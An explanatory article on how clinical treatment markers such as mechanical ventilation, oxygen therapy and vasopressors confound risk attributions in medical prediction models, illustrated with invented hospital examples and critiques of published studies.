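# How treatment confounds risk explanations drawn from clinical data: ventilation, oxygen and other markers of severity

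## What does it mean for treatment to confound a risk explanation?

A risk model is a formula or program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as death before leaving hospital. Researchers fit these models to the records of earlier patients, and usually publish an explanation that lists which variables raised or lowered the estimates and by how much. But clinicians had judged how ill each of those patients was and given the most intensive treatment to the ones who seemed worst, so the treatment records partly reflect how ill patients looked. An explanation drawn from such data can therefore make a treatment look dangerous when the danger came from the illness that prompted it. Epidemiologists call this distortion confounding.

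A recent model for sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection, is a typical case. In *Personalized sepsis mortality prediction*, Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 407 adults in intensive care at one hospital in Huzhou, China. From 48 candidate variables, they selected seven to predict death in hospital: mechanical ventilation, drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors), the severity score APACHE II, age, abdominal infection, a hormone that a strained heart releases, and white blood cell count. They ranked the seven with SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. Mechanical ventilation came first and vasopressors second. For one patient who survived, the model's low estimate of the risk of death came mainly from a modest APACHE II score and the absence of a ventilator.

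Weng and colleagues describe ventilation and vasopressors as indicators of how severe the disease is. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that SHAP helps to identify "modifiable risk factors", which could suggest that a top risk factor such as ventilation should be avoided. The first interpretation is almost certainly better, because a patient whose lungs are failing will usually die without a ventilator.

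### How a hospital record comes about

Intensive care units look after patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. In mechanical ventilation, a machine does some or all of the work of breathing. In invasive ventilation, the air passes through a tube in the windpipe. Intubation is the placement of that tube. Clinicians intubate patients whose lungs cannot take up enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide, and also patients who are too deeply unconscious to keep their airway open.

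A nurse on an ordinary ward notices that a woman with pneumonia is breathing fast and has become confused. The nurse calls a doctor, who suspects sepsis, orders blood cultures and a blood gas test, turns up the oxygen, and an hour later decides to intubate. Each of these steps leaves a timestamped entry in her record, as does her eventual death or discharge, the outcome that a model will later be built to predict. Her colour, the effort in her breathing and the doctor's growing alarm leave at most a line of free text. *Unmeasured severity* is the part of a patient's illness that clinicians noticed and acted on but that is missing from the data. A *treatment marker* is a recorded variable that shows, directly or indirectly, that a patient received treatment, such as ventilator status, the amount of oxygen in the inhaled gas, or a test ordered on suspicion.

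Even without its result, a test order can help predict whether a patient will survive. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals and found that the presence of an order was significantly associated with three-year survival for 233 of 272 kinds of laboratory test, whatever the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Hospital routine explains much of this. Staff draw most blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round, according to the 2024 review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, and a sample at an odd hour often means that somebody was worried. The review describes how researchers mistook daily swings of glucose in critically ill patients for a biological rhythm, when more intensive sampling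 of the sicker patients had produced at least part of the pattern. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) lists suspicion-driven testing, and more frequent testing as disease worsens, among the main biases in its cancer data.

Several measurements recur in this literature. Oxygen saturation (SpO2) is the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, estimated by a sensor on the skin. FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas, 0.21 for ordinary air and 1.0 for pure oxygen. The P/F ratio is the oxygen pressure in arterial blood (PaO2), in millimetres of mercury, divided by FiO2. A patient with a PaO2 of 60 while breathing 50% oxygen has a ratio of 120, whereas healthy lungs would give 350 or more. The Glasgow Coma Scale grades consciousness from 3 to 15 by eye opening, speech and movement.

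The SOFA score grades each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the results. European intensive care specialists devised it in 1994, as *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* (2026) recounts. A revised version, described in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (2025), has since been validated in more than a million patients. Many studies compute SOFA scores from MIMIC, a family of databases of de-identified intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022.

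Several of these measurements partly reflect treatment. A clinician sets the FiO2. A patient with a tube in the windpipe cannot speak, which complicates scoring on the coma scale. The revised SOFA score includes ventilator status in its respiratory part and vasopressor use in its cardiovascular part (*Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, 2026). Deleting ventilator status from a model's inputs may therefore still leave treatment markers in the severity score.

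### What the numbers report

If 20 of 100 patients die, the risk of death is 20% and the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 50 of 100 die in another group, the odds are 1. The *odds ratio* is one group's odds divided by the other's. Here it is 4, although the risk is only two and a half times as high. An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the corresponding risk ratio, and the gap is wide when the outcome is common, as death often is in intensive care. An *unadjusted odds ratio* is calculated without accounting for any other variable. An *adjusted odds ratio* comes from a regression model and compares patients who differ in one variable but have the same values for the other variables in the model.

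A *risk attribution* is any statement of how much a variable contributes to risk, such as an odds ratio. A coefficient in a regression model is the amount the model's estimate changes per unit change in one variable when the others stay fixed. A risk curve shows how the estimate changes over a variable's whole range, for instance as oxygen saturation rises from 80% to 100%. A SHAP value applies to a single patient. A rule from cooperative game theory divides the difference between her prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, and each input's share is its SHAP value. Researchers can read coefficients and curves directly from a *glass-box model*, one whose workings are open to inspection, but they mostly use SHAP on models too complicated to read. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue that both kinds of explanation recover patterns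 in the data behind the model, and that neither supports a causal reading without further assumptions.

The word "independent" is especially easy to misread, because it means only that an association remains after adjustment for the variables in the model. *Effect modification by chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, anion gap, and serum creatinine* (2026), a study of 673 sepsis patients, reports an "independent" association between ventilation and death within 28 days, with an odds ratio of 2.62 after adjustment for 25 variables. That association may still depend on whatever made the doctor decide to intubate, and we cannot tell from the odds ratio whether it does.

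### Confounder, mediator, collider

Two variables can go together in a dataset for several reasons, and researchers keep the reasons apart with small diagrams in which an arrow runs from cause to effect. A *confounder* is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome:

> ventilation ← severity → death

Severe illness makes patients more likely to be ventilated and more likely to die. Ventilated patients would therefore die more often than others even if ventilation had no effect, and they may die more often even if it saves many of them. When the confounder is the reason for treatment, this distortion is called *confounding by indication*. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, regard it as a particular threat in intensive care, because severity so often guides the choice of treatment there. They simulated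 a treatment that multiplied the odds of death by 0.6 and that clinicians gave mostly to the sickest patients. Without adjustment, the treatment appeared to multiply the odds by 1.6.

Real odds ratios can be far larger. *Mortality Associated with Intensive Care Unit Admission and Mechanical Ventilation* (2026) reviews deaths from acute chest syndrome, a lung complication of sickle cell disease. In one national dataset, the odds of death were 67.53 times as high for patients ventilated for less than 96 hours as for patients who were not ventilated, and 8.73 times as high for those ventilated longer. The reviewers treat ventilation as largely a marker of severity and attribute much of the association to confounding by indication. The smaller ratio for longer ventilation is another reason for caution. A ventilated patient who dies on the second day never reaches 96 hours, so early deaths are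 counted in the shorter-ventilation group.

If the data captured severity completely, comparing equally ill patients would remove this confounding. In practice the data capture severity incompletely or with error, so some *residual confounding* remains after adjustment. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also write that their method of choosing variables, which keeps the strongest predictors and shrinks the rest towards zero, inherently controls for confounding. That claim is hard to accept because, as van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The risks of risk assessment*, variables chosen for predictive performance will not in general be the ones that remove confounding. A variable can strongly influence the decision to intubate and still add little to a prediction once ventilator status is in the model.

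A *mediator* lies on the path from the treatment to the outcome:

> ventilation → severity the next day → death

A ventilator may restore a patient's oxygen or injure the lungs, and this affects the outcome through her condition the next day. An analyst who adjusts for next-day severity therefore removes part of the effect under study. As Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) put it in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, the treatment may not get "credit" for it. Severity is a confounder when measured before intubation and a mediator when measured afterwards, but a dataset may not distinguish the two. For example, the APACHE II scores in the Huzhou study use the worst values from the 24 hours after sepsis began, when some patients may already have been on a ventilator.

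A *collider* is a common effect of two variables:

> ventilation → admission to intensive care ← severity → death

Suppose a hospital sends every ventilated patient to intensive care but sends other patients only if they are gravely ill. The unit will include some ventilated patients who are not otherwise very ill, such as a young man who took an overdose and needs his airway protected, while every patient there without a ventilator will be gravely ill. A study restricted to the unit will therefore make ventilation look safer than it would look across the whole hospital. This bias works in the opposite direction to confounding by indication, and nobody can tell from the odds ratio how far the two biases cancel out.

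Carriero and colleagues put all three structures into one simulated dataset of 20,000 hospital patients, trained a model to predict kidney disease and examined it with SHAP. The strongest predictor was a prescription for insulin. Insulin had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation; diabetes caused both the prescription and the disease, but was not among the model's inputs. Smoking did cause kidney disease but ranked last, because it acted through high blood pressure, which was already in the model. Because the data covered only people in hospital, higher age appeared to lower the risk, although in the simulation it raised it. The model still predicted well on new data, with an area under the curve of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reader could not tell from this accuracy that three of the attributions would be misleading if read as causes. The ventilator in the sepsis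 model is in much the same position as the insulin.

### Who is at risk, what the model uses, and what would change the outcome

Carriero and colleagues use the statistician Galit Shmueli's division of statistical work into describing, predicting and explaining. For a risk attribution, it helps to turn this division into three questions: who is at risk, what does the model use, and what would change the outcome? People often take one number as the answer to all three.

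Patients on ventilators die more often than other patients, so a doctor preparing a family for bad news is right to consider ventilator status. A SHAP ranking can also be correct about what a model uses, as it is for the sepsis model, whose estimates depend more on ventilator status than on age. But neither the death rate nor the ranking is enough to tell whether a particular patient would do better without the ventilator. That requires comparing her outcomes under two courses of treatment, and she will get only one. A treatment marker can therefore predict risk accurately and still be a poor basis for choosing treatment. Some researchers state this limit explicitly. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026), which studied patients in neurological intensive care, ventilation ranks second after the coma scale, and the caption to the ranking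 warns against reading the values as independent or causal effects.

Van Geloven and colleagues use the PREDICT model of cardiovascular risk to show how easily a user can mistake a difference in predicted risk for the effect of a treatment. Researchers built the model from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, and its inputs include blood pressure medication. For a woman who smokes and takes the medication, it gives a five-year risk of 11%. If only the medication entry is changed to "no", the estimate falls to 8%. The 8% describes women who happened not to be taking the medication, many of whom probably never had the history of high blood pressure that leads to a prescription, so it is not a reason to stop her treatment. To make that decision, her doctor needs a *prediction under intervention*, an estimate of her risk if she were to stop. An analyst who estimates this from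 ordinary records has to assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome, and Tjandra and colleagues stress that this assumption cannot be verified with observational data.

Confounding by treatment becomes serious when a hospital intends to act on the risk estimate. In *Improving mortality prediction in critically ill cancer patients*, Nieto, Aya and colleagues (2026) built a model from 997 patients in Bogotá and propose it as a triage tool for the first 24 hours of intensive care, to help identify patients who may benefit from more aggressive treatment. The model's most influential predictor of death in the unit is ventilatory support, which here includes high-flow oxygen and mask ventilation. Nieto and colleagues advise against using the estimate alone to limit treatment. They also write that they excluded length of stay and therapeutic objective because these reflect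 later decisions, although both appear in their ranking of predictors. But ventilatory support is also a clinical decision. If two patients are equally breathless and the team has put only one on support, the model is likely to give the other a lower risk of death, just as the team is deciding whether to do more for him.

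## Why does ventilation look dangerous in an unadjusted odds ratio, and does adjustment repair it?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital treats 14,000 patients, of whom 4,000 are severely ill and 10,000 are mildly ill. Doctors ventilate 3,000 of the severely ill patients. They also ventilate 1,000 of the mildly ill patients, for example to protect their airways during an overdose. In both groups ventilation lowers the risk of death, and severity is the only factor that affects both the decision to ventilate and the outcome.

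| | Ventilated | Died | Not ventilated | Died | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3,000 | 1,200 (40%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 0.67 |
| Mild | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 0.79 |
| All patients | 4,000 | 1,240 (31%) | 10,000 | 950 (9.5%) | 4.28 |

Ventilation helps when the comparison accounts for how ill each patient was. A researcher who has only the bottom row, however, will find an odds ratio of 4.28 and may well conclude that ventilators kill people. Both calculations are correct, but the bottom row compares groups that differ in severity, with 75% of the ventilated patients severely ill, against 10% of the others. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

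We can separate the effect of ventilation from the effect of this difference by asking what would have happened to the 4,000 ventilated patients without ventilators. Half of the 3,000 severe patients would have died, and so would 5% of the 1,000 mild ones. That makes 1,550 deaths, or 38.75%. In fact 1,240 died, or 31%, so ventilation lowered their risk by 7.75 percentage points and saved 310 lives. The patients who never had a ventilator died at a rate of only 9.5%. They were 29.25 points better off than the ventilated patients would have been without treatment, and ventilation had nothing to do with that gap. The observed difference of 21.5 points is the sum of the two parts:

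> observed difference = effect on the ventilated + confounding bias
>
> 21.5 = −7.75 + 29.25

The bias is nearly four times as large as the effect and has the opposite sign.

### The omitted-variable formula

The same result follows from a general formula for what happens when an analyst leaves a confounder out of a linear regression:

> b = τ + γ × δ

Here *b* is the difference the analyst finds between treated and untreated patients, and τ is the effect of the treatment. The omitted variable raises the risk by γ when treatment stays the same, and it is higher by δ among the treated. In the example, severe illness raises the risk of death by 45 percentage points among unventilated patients (50% against 5%), so γ is 45. Severe illness is 65 percentage points more common among the ventilated (75% against 10%), so δ is 0.65. The product γδ is 29.25, the bias calculated above. Because ventilation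 helps severe patients more than mild ones, τ must be the average effect on the ventilated for the sum to be exact.

The product γ × δ is called omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if the omitted variable has no bearing on the outcome or is equally common in both groups. The formula does not include the number of patients, so a larger dataset makes the estimate more precise without reducing the bias. When the regression already includes other variables, δ is the remaining difference in the omitted variable between treated and untreated patients with the same values of those variables. The formula is only a rough guide for logistic regression, which produces most of the odds ratios in medical journals, for a reason explained below.

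### A severity record that is wrong for one patient in five

Adjusting for severity would recover the benefit if severity were recorded perfectly. Now suppose that the record lists 20% of severe patients as mild and 20% of mild patients as severe, and that these errors are random and unrelated to who received a ventilator.

| Recorded as | Ventilated | Died | Not ventilated | Died | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
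| Severe | 2,600 | 968 (37.2%) | 2,600 | 490 (18.8%) | 2.55 |
| Mild | 1,400 | 272 (19.4%) | 7,400 | 460 (6.2%) | 3.64 |

Ventilation now looks harmful in both severity groups, although it helps everyone. Of the patients recorded as severe, 2,400 of the 2,600 ventilated patients really are severe, but only 800 of the 2,600 unventilated patients are. The hospital has so many mild, unventilated patients that a 20% error rate misclassifies 1,800 of them as severe. The unventilated group is therefore far healthier than the ventilated group, though the researcher believes they are equally ill.

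Averaged over the ventilated patients, ventilation appears to raise the risk of death by 21.5 percentage points before adjustment and 16.6 after it, when it actually lowers the risk by 7.75. Adjusting for a severity record that is right for four patients in five therefore removes only about a sixth of the bias. The bias that remains is called *residual confounding*. In this example, even a 3% error rate in the record would bring the adjusted risk difference close to zero and hide the benefit.

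Errors in real records are probably less simple. Intensive care scores often use the worst value in a period, and a patient who has blood tests every few hours has more chances to produce a bad value than one tested once a day. If ventilated patients are also tested more often, the score may overstate their severity relative to other patients'. That error would bias the adjusted estimate in the opposite direction, so a researcher cannot assume that the true value is a little below the adjusted odds ratio.

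Many researchers replace ordinary regression with a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a patient with given recorded characteristics receives the treatment. They match treated and untreated patients with similar scores, or weight patients to make the two groups alike, and usually report how well the recorded characteristics balance afterwards. In the example, weighting the unventilated patients to resemble the ventilated ones would balance recorded severity perfectly, with 65% recorded as severe in each group. But 75% of the ventilated patients would truly be severe, against 21% of the weighted comparison group. Good balance on recorded variables is useful, but researchers cannot detect this gap from it.

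Every method of adjustment also needs untreated patients to compare with treated ones. The invented hospital had 1,000 severely ill patients who were not ventilated, but a real hospital may have almost none, because doctors intubate nearly everyone whose lungs are failing. Tjandra and colleagues call this requirement *overlap*. Every patient must have some chance of receiving the treatment and, when two options are compared, some chance of not receiving it. They suggest checking overlap with a model that predicts who will be treated. If a well-built model can do this very accurately, overlap is poor, and the data contain few patients about whom doctors might have decided either way.

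### When an odds ratio changes without any confounding

Adjustment can change an odds ratio for a purely arithmetical reason as well as by removing confounding. Researchers often take the whole change as a measure of how much confounding they have removed, which can mislead them.

Suppose a randomized trial tests a harmful treatment in two equally large groups of patients, with half of each group treated. In the low-risk group, 20% of untreated and 50% of treated patients die. In the high-risk group, 50% of untreated and 80% of treated patients die. The odds ratio is 4 in each group. When the groups are pooled, 35% of untreated and 65% of treated patients die, which gives an odds ratio of 3.45. The treated and untreated patients have the same mix of low and high risk, so there is no confounding, but adjusting for risk group still changes the odds ratio from 3.45 to 4.

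The pooled odds ratio is lower because pooling averages the risks, and odds do not rise in proportion to risk. The odds of death among treated patients are 1 in the low-risk group and 4 in the high-risk group, which average 2.5, but the pooled risk of 65% corresponds to odds of only 1.86. Statisticians call the odds ratio *non-collapsible* for this reason. Both odds ratios are correct: it is 4 between treated and untreated patients in the same risk group, and 3.45 between the treated and untreated populations as a whole.

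The risk difference does not have this problem, and is 30 points in each group and in the pooled data. The risk ratio does not have it either, as Pearce (2026) explains in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*. In the trial it is 2.5 and 1.6 in the two groups and 1.86 overall, which is a weighted average of the two. Hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which patients die over time, are non-collapsible like odds ratios. *Making apples from oranges* stresses that adding a variable that predicts the outcome changes the odds ratio even in an ideal trial of unlimited size. In its logistic model, treatment multiplies each patient's odds by 10 and baseline risks vary enormously. Averaging over the patients gives risks of about 61.5% with treatment and 50% without, so the pooled odds ratio is only 1.6.

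Because of non-collapsibility, adjusting for a variable that predicts death but is unrelated to treatment generally moves the odds ratio away from 1. Adjusting for a strong predictor that is also a confounder can therefore lower the odds ratio for ventilation by removing some confounding and, at the same time, push it back up. A small net change does not prove that there was little confounding to remove. However, non-collapsibility cannot move an odds ratio across 1, so the change from 4.28 to 0.67 and 0.79 in the invented hospital has to come from confounding. To see how much adjustment has achieved, a researcher can use the model to calculate risks with and without ventilation for the same set of patients and compare the risk differences.

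### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers commonly describe the patients in Table 1 and report a regression in Table 2, with one row for each variable. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of interpreting every row in the same way. The adjustment variables that are right for one row are often wrong for another.

The invented hospital shows why, even with perfect records. A model that contains ventilation and true severity gives the right answer for ventilation. Its severity row leaves out part of severity's effect, because severe illness affects survival partly by prompting doctors to ventilate. Under the hospital's usual care, 42.5% of severe patients and 4.9% of mild patients die, so the *total effect* of severity is 37.6 percentage points. The difference would be 45 points if the hospital ventilated nobody and 36 if it ventilated everybody. These are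 *direct effects*, with ventilation held fixed, and the regression estimates effects of this kind. To learn how dangerous severe illness is in this hospital, a reader needs a second model without ventilation.

Westreich and Greenland consider a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Smoking and age may affect both, so the model includes them. If these are the only confounders, the HIV coefficient is a total effect. The smoking coefficient leaves out any effect that smoking has through HIV infection, and the age coefficient leaves out effects through both smoking and HIV. If an unrecorded factor affects only smoking and stroke, the HIV coefficient is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the only route by which the factor could distort it. But the smoking coefficient is now confounded. The age coefficient is also biased, because smoking is a collider, affected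 by both age and the unrecorded factor, and adjusting for it creates an association between the two.

Suppose a team studies whether diabetes raises the risk of death in sepsis and includes ventilation as a covariate. If the team has thought hard about the common causes of diabetes and death but not about why doctors intubate, its odds ratio for ventilation will be badly confounded, even if the one for diabetes isn't. Adjusting for ventilation will also remove from the diabetes odds ratio any harm that diabetes does by causing the respiratory failure that leads to ventilation.

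Westreich and Greenland recommend that papers print estimates only for the exposure under study and list the adjustment variables in a footnote, or fit a separate model for each variable of interest. Authors who want to report direct effects should label them as such. Westreich and Greenland also note that some direct effects correspond to interventions nobody would carry out, such as holding a person's smoking constant as they age. Another example is the direct effect of severity in a hospital that ventilates nobody.

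*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025), a primer for stroke researchers, calls the coefficients of adjustment variables "not worth reporting" when the aim is to estimate a causal effect. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, defend reporting them in exploratory work, for example on a new disease, as long as researchers describe them as associations within one model. They object to phrases such as "protective factor" and "increased risk", which can lead clinicians to act on the number. That danger seems greater for treatments than for most variables, because a doctor can decide not to intubate a patient but cannot change the patient's age.

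### Published odds ratios for ventilation

*Comparing Respiratory Support Modalities in Pediatric Asthma Exacerbation* (2026) pools studies of children with severe asthma attacks. Of 6,360 children on invasive ventilation, 332 died, compared with 2 of 5,042 on non-invasive ventilation, which is delivered through a mask or similar device. The unadjusted odds ratio is about 139. The reviewers could not adjust for severity using the data from these studies, and they expected confounding by indication.

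*Effect modification by chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, anion gap, and serum creatinine*, the sepsis study from Fuqing, China, cited earlier, reports the odds ratio for death with ventilation before and after adjustment. Of the 507 ventilated patients, 56.0% died within 28 days, compared with 29.5% of the 166 others. The unadjusted odds ratio is 3.04 (95% confidence interval 2.09 to 4.43), and the adjusted one is 2.62 (1.67 to 4.11). The study adjusted for 25 variables: age, sex, body mass index, seven chronic diseases, the APACHE II severity score, heart rate, blood pressure, eleven laboratory results and the type of antibiotic treatment.

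This list is long, but it has no separate variable for blood oxygen, breathing rate or consciousness, which are the most obvious reasons for intubation. APACHE II includes all three but merges them with many other measurements into one number, so a patient with failing lungs can have the same score as one with failing kidneys. The score was also missing for 11% of patients, and the researchers filled it in statistically. As in the Huzhou study, the scores cover a 24-hour period in which some patients may already have been on a ventilator, and the researchers did not uniformly record when ventilation began.

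The paper concludes that the association goes well beyond what severity and chronic disease would explain, and it calls for judicious use of ventilation. The numbers do not support so firm a conclusion. In the invented hospital, ventilation was saving lives throughout, yet adjustment for a noisy severity record reduced the odds ratio only from 4.28 to 2.55 and 3.64. In Fuqing, the drop from 3.04 to 2.62 is compatible with harm, no effect, or a benefit hidden by residual confounding.

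*Independence weights for causal inference with continuous treatments* (Huling, Greifer and Chen, 2021) suggests how much the missing oxygen measurements matter. The researchers studied 4,933 ventilated patients in the MIMIC-III database and asked whether more forceful ventilation raises the risk of death. They describe arterial oxygen pressure and the P/F ratio as critical confounders, because both are strongly associated with death and the P/F ratio is central to ventilation guidelines. They had 73 variables from before treatment, but note that their method still depends on researchers having collected a sufficient set of confounders.

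Adjusting for the P/F ratio may still not be enough, because it also matters when the ratio is measured. In *Mechanical ventilation as an independent risk factor for mortality in COVID-19-related ARDS*, Rodriguez Lima, Molano-González and colleagues (2026) studied 1,724 patients in Bogotá with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs. Of the 897 ventilated patients, 586 died, compared with 187 of the 827 others. The paper does not report an unadjusted odds ratio, but these counts give 6.45. Weighting by a propensity score that covered age, sex, chronic disease, laboratory results, steroid use and the P/F ratio at admission raised it to 7.67 (6.20 to 9.48).

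The increase is puzzling because the paper describes the ventilated patients as older and with worse oxygenation at the outset, so adjusting for these differences should have lowered the estimate. Non-collapsibility does not explain it, since the risk ratio also rose, from 2.89 to 3.18. The confidence interval includes the unadjusted value, so the rise may mean little. It matters more that the weighting hardly changed the estimate, although it balanced all the recorded variables well. The P/F ratio at admission differed only moderately between patients who survived and those who died, with medians of 184 and 156. The lowest ratio during the hospital stay differed far more, with medians of 118 and 68. Many patients evidently got worse after admission, and their doctors presumably intubated them for that reason, but the propensity score used only the admission value. Adding the lowest value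 would not solve the problem, because some patients may have reached it on the ventilator, which would make it a mediator. Proper adjustment would need the ratio measured just before each decision to intubate or wait.

The choice of method can also change the adjusted odds ratio considerably. *The association between mechanical ventilation and in-hospital mortality* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an adjusted odds ratio of 1.85 from regression on 12,480 patients in American cardiac intensive care units, but 4.16 after propensity score matching. Matching changes which patients are compared, so some difference is to be expected, but one this large should prompt questions. The death rates should too. The paper gives them as 16.0% for ventilated patients and 4.7% for the others both before and after matching, even though matching discarded more than a quarter of the ventilated patients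 and most of the others. The paper nevertheless advises clinicians to be cautious about starting ventilation.

Besch, Kellner and colleagues (2026) interpret a similar result more carefully in *Invasive ventilation and association with outcomes in heart failure-related cardiogenic shock*. Among 1,010 patients whose hearts could no longer supply enough blood, ventilation had an adjusted odds ratio of 2.56 for death in hospital. The adjustment covered age, sex, body mass index, earlier resuscitation, blood acidity and lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. More than half of the ventilated patients had been resuscitated, compared with 11% of the others, and the data contained no neurological scores. The team therefore considers confounding by indication likely, since some patients may have been ventilated because of brain damage. They do not rule out that ventilation itself adds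 to the risk, because the pressure in the chest can reduce the heart's output.

Positive associations of this kind turn up in many datasets, and Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, found adjusted estimates pointing to harm in three large intensive care databases. But the association is not always positive. In *Host factors, inflammatory markers, and clinical outcomes of Naegleria fowleri meningoencephalitis* (2026), a study of a rare brain infection caused by an amoeba, 26 of 70 ventilated patients died, compared with 35 of 64 others. The odds ratio is 0.49 before adjustment and 0.53 (0.25 to 1.11) after adjustment for age, sex, diabetes, asthma, coma and early treatment. Intensive support may improve survival, as the paper suggests, but the ventilated patients had also reached a well-equipped hospital and lived long enough to be intubated.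 A treatment marker can reflect access to care as well as severity, and here the two would bias the odds ratio in opposite directions.

### Early deaths from COVID-19

Some early COVID-19 reports gave extremely high death rates among ventilated patients, and people wondered whether the ventilators were causing the deaths. Confounding by indication was one reason for caution. Another was that some reports counted only completed hospital stays, which inflates the death rate even without a comparison group.

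Suppose a hospital has ventilated 1,000 patients by the time its researchers close the dataset. Of these, 250 have died, 50 have gone home and 700 are still in hospital. Among completed stays, the death rate is 250 out of 300, or 83%. If 210 of the remaining 700 eventually die, the final rate will be 46%. The early figure is too high because patients who die on a ventilator often do so within days, whereas survivors have to come off the machine and recover before going home. Counting everyone still in hospital as a survivor would give 25%, which is too low. Unventilated patients usually leave sooner, so their early death rate is closer to its final value, and comparing the two groups exaggerates the danger of ventilation.

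Incomplete stays cannot explain every high death rate among ventilated patients. *The outcome of COVID‐19 patients in the intensive care unit in Sudan* reports that 98.7% of ventilated patients died and suggests complications of intubation as a possible reason, but late intubation and shortages of staff or equipment could produce the same figure. In Bogotá, where Rodriguez Lima and colleagues had outcomes at discharge for all their patients, 65% of those on ventilators died. Waiting for every stay to end removes the bias from incomplete stays, but not confounding by indication.

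## How does an oxygen measurement come to stand for treatment and severity?

Oxygen saturation depends on treatment as well as illness, because clinicians turn the oxygen up when saturation falls below a target and down when it rises above. Nobody can tell from a patient's saturation how severe the illness is without also knowing how much oxygen support the patient is receiving. A researcher who distrusts the odds ratio for ventilation therefore can't remove the influence of treatment by dropping ventilator status from the model and keeping only measurements of the body, such as saturation.

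Suppose two patients both have an oxygen saturation of 95%, but one is breathing room air, which is 21% oxygen, and the other is breathing 60% oxygen through a mask. Dividing saturation by the fraction of inhaled oxygen gives 452 for the first patient and 158 for the second. The second patient's lungs take up oxygen far less well, and without the mask her saturation would probably fall to a dangerous level. A model that receives only the saturation gets the same value for both patients.

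This distorts a risk attribution in two ways, and a second invented hospital illustrates both. It has 10,000 patients, and all 2,000 with failing lungs receive oxygen.

| Lungs | Breathing | Saturation | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Air | Normal | 8,000 | 80 (1%) |
| Failing | Oxygen | Normal | 1,500 | 150 (10%) |
| Failing | Oxygen | Low | 500 | 100 (20%) |

A model given only the saturation compares the bottom row with the other two rows combined. Of the patients with low saturation, 20% die, compared with 230 of the other 9,500, or 2.4%, so low saturation appears to multiply the risk by more than eight. Among patients with failing lungs, it only doubles the risk, and even that may overstate its effect, since the patients whose saturation stays low despite oxygen probably have the worst lungs. A severe lack of oxygen does damage organs, so low saturation itself accounts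 for some of the eightfold increase, and the illness that accompanies it accounts for the rest.

The second distortion affects the 1,500 patients in the middle row. Their risk of death is 10%, but the model predicts 2.4% because oxygen has made their saturation look like a healthy person's.

Adding a variable for oxygen treatment would correct the model's predictions but not the explanation. Among patients with normal saturation, those on oxygen die ten times as often as those breathing room air. The model will attribute that difference to the oxygen, even if the oxygen is keeping the treated patients alive.

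Grouping patients by oxygen saturation can be misleading. *Structural Causal Model with Expert Augmented Knowledge* (Gani, Kethireddy and colleagues, 2020) uses MIMIC-III to compare ventilated patients under a "conservative" oxygen strategy, with saturation between 88 and 95%, and a "liberal" one, with saturation of 96% or more. Despite its label, the conservative group received more oxygen, with an average FiO2 of 0.59 against 0.47 in the liberal group, although its average saturation was lower (94.25% against 97.88%). The average oxygen pressures of 89.8 and 121.3 correspond to P/F ratios of roughly 152 and 258, so the conservative group had much worse lungs. Many of these patients were probably in that group because their saturation would not go any higher, whatever their doctors were aiming for.

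Gani and colleagues adjusted for confounding with a causal diagram built from the data and expert knowledge. Adjustment left the estimated risk of death within 90 days at 54% for the conservative group but lowered it from 34.1% to 29.8% for the liberal group, which widened the gap. This result did not match that of the pilot randomized trial the study was designed to imitate. Residual confounding by lung function seems more likely to explain most of the 24-point gap than a difference of three or four points in oxygen saturation.

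Confounding can distort a risk attribution even when every oxygen reading is accurate. It is separate from sensor error, such as the tendency of pulse oximeters to overestimate saturation in patients with dark skin.

### How severity scores count oxygen

Designers of bedside scores have long known that an oxygen saturation means little unless you also know what oxygen the patient is receiving. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score to decide which patients need urgent review. It adds up points for six vital signs, and a total of 5 or more calls for an urgent response. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the rules for the current version, NEWS2. A saturation of 96% or more scores 0, 94 to 95% scores 1, 92 to 93% scores 2, and anything lower scores 3. Any patient who needs supplemental oxygen gets 2 more points.

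The 2 points are included because they improve prediction, which does not imply that oxygen harms patients. The Royal College of Physicians explains that patients who need oxygen are at greater clinical risk, and that literature reviews and an analysis of hospital data had found that counting oxygen made such scores more precise. In a later test on almost 200,000 sets of observations from one British hospital, the original 2012 score, which already included the 2 points, was better than 33 others at identifying patients who would die, suffer a cardiac arrest or go to intensive care unexpectedly within 24 hours.

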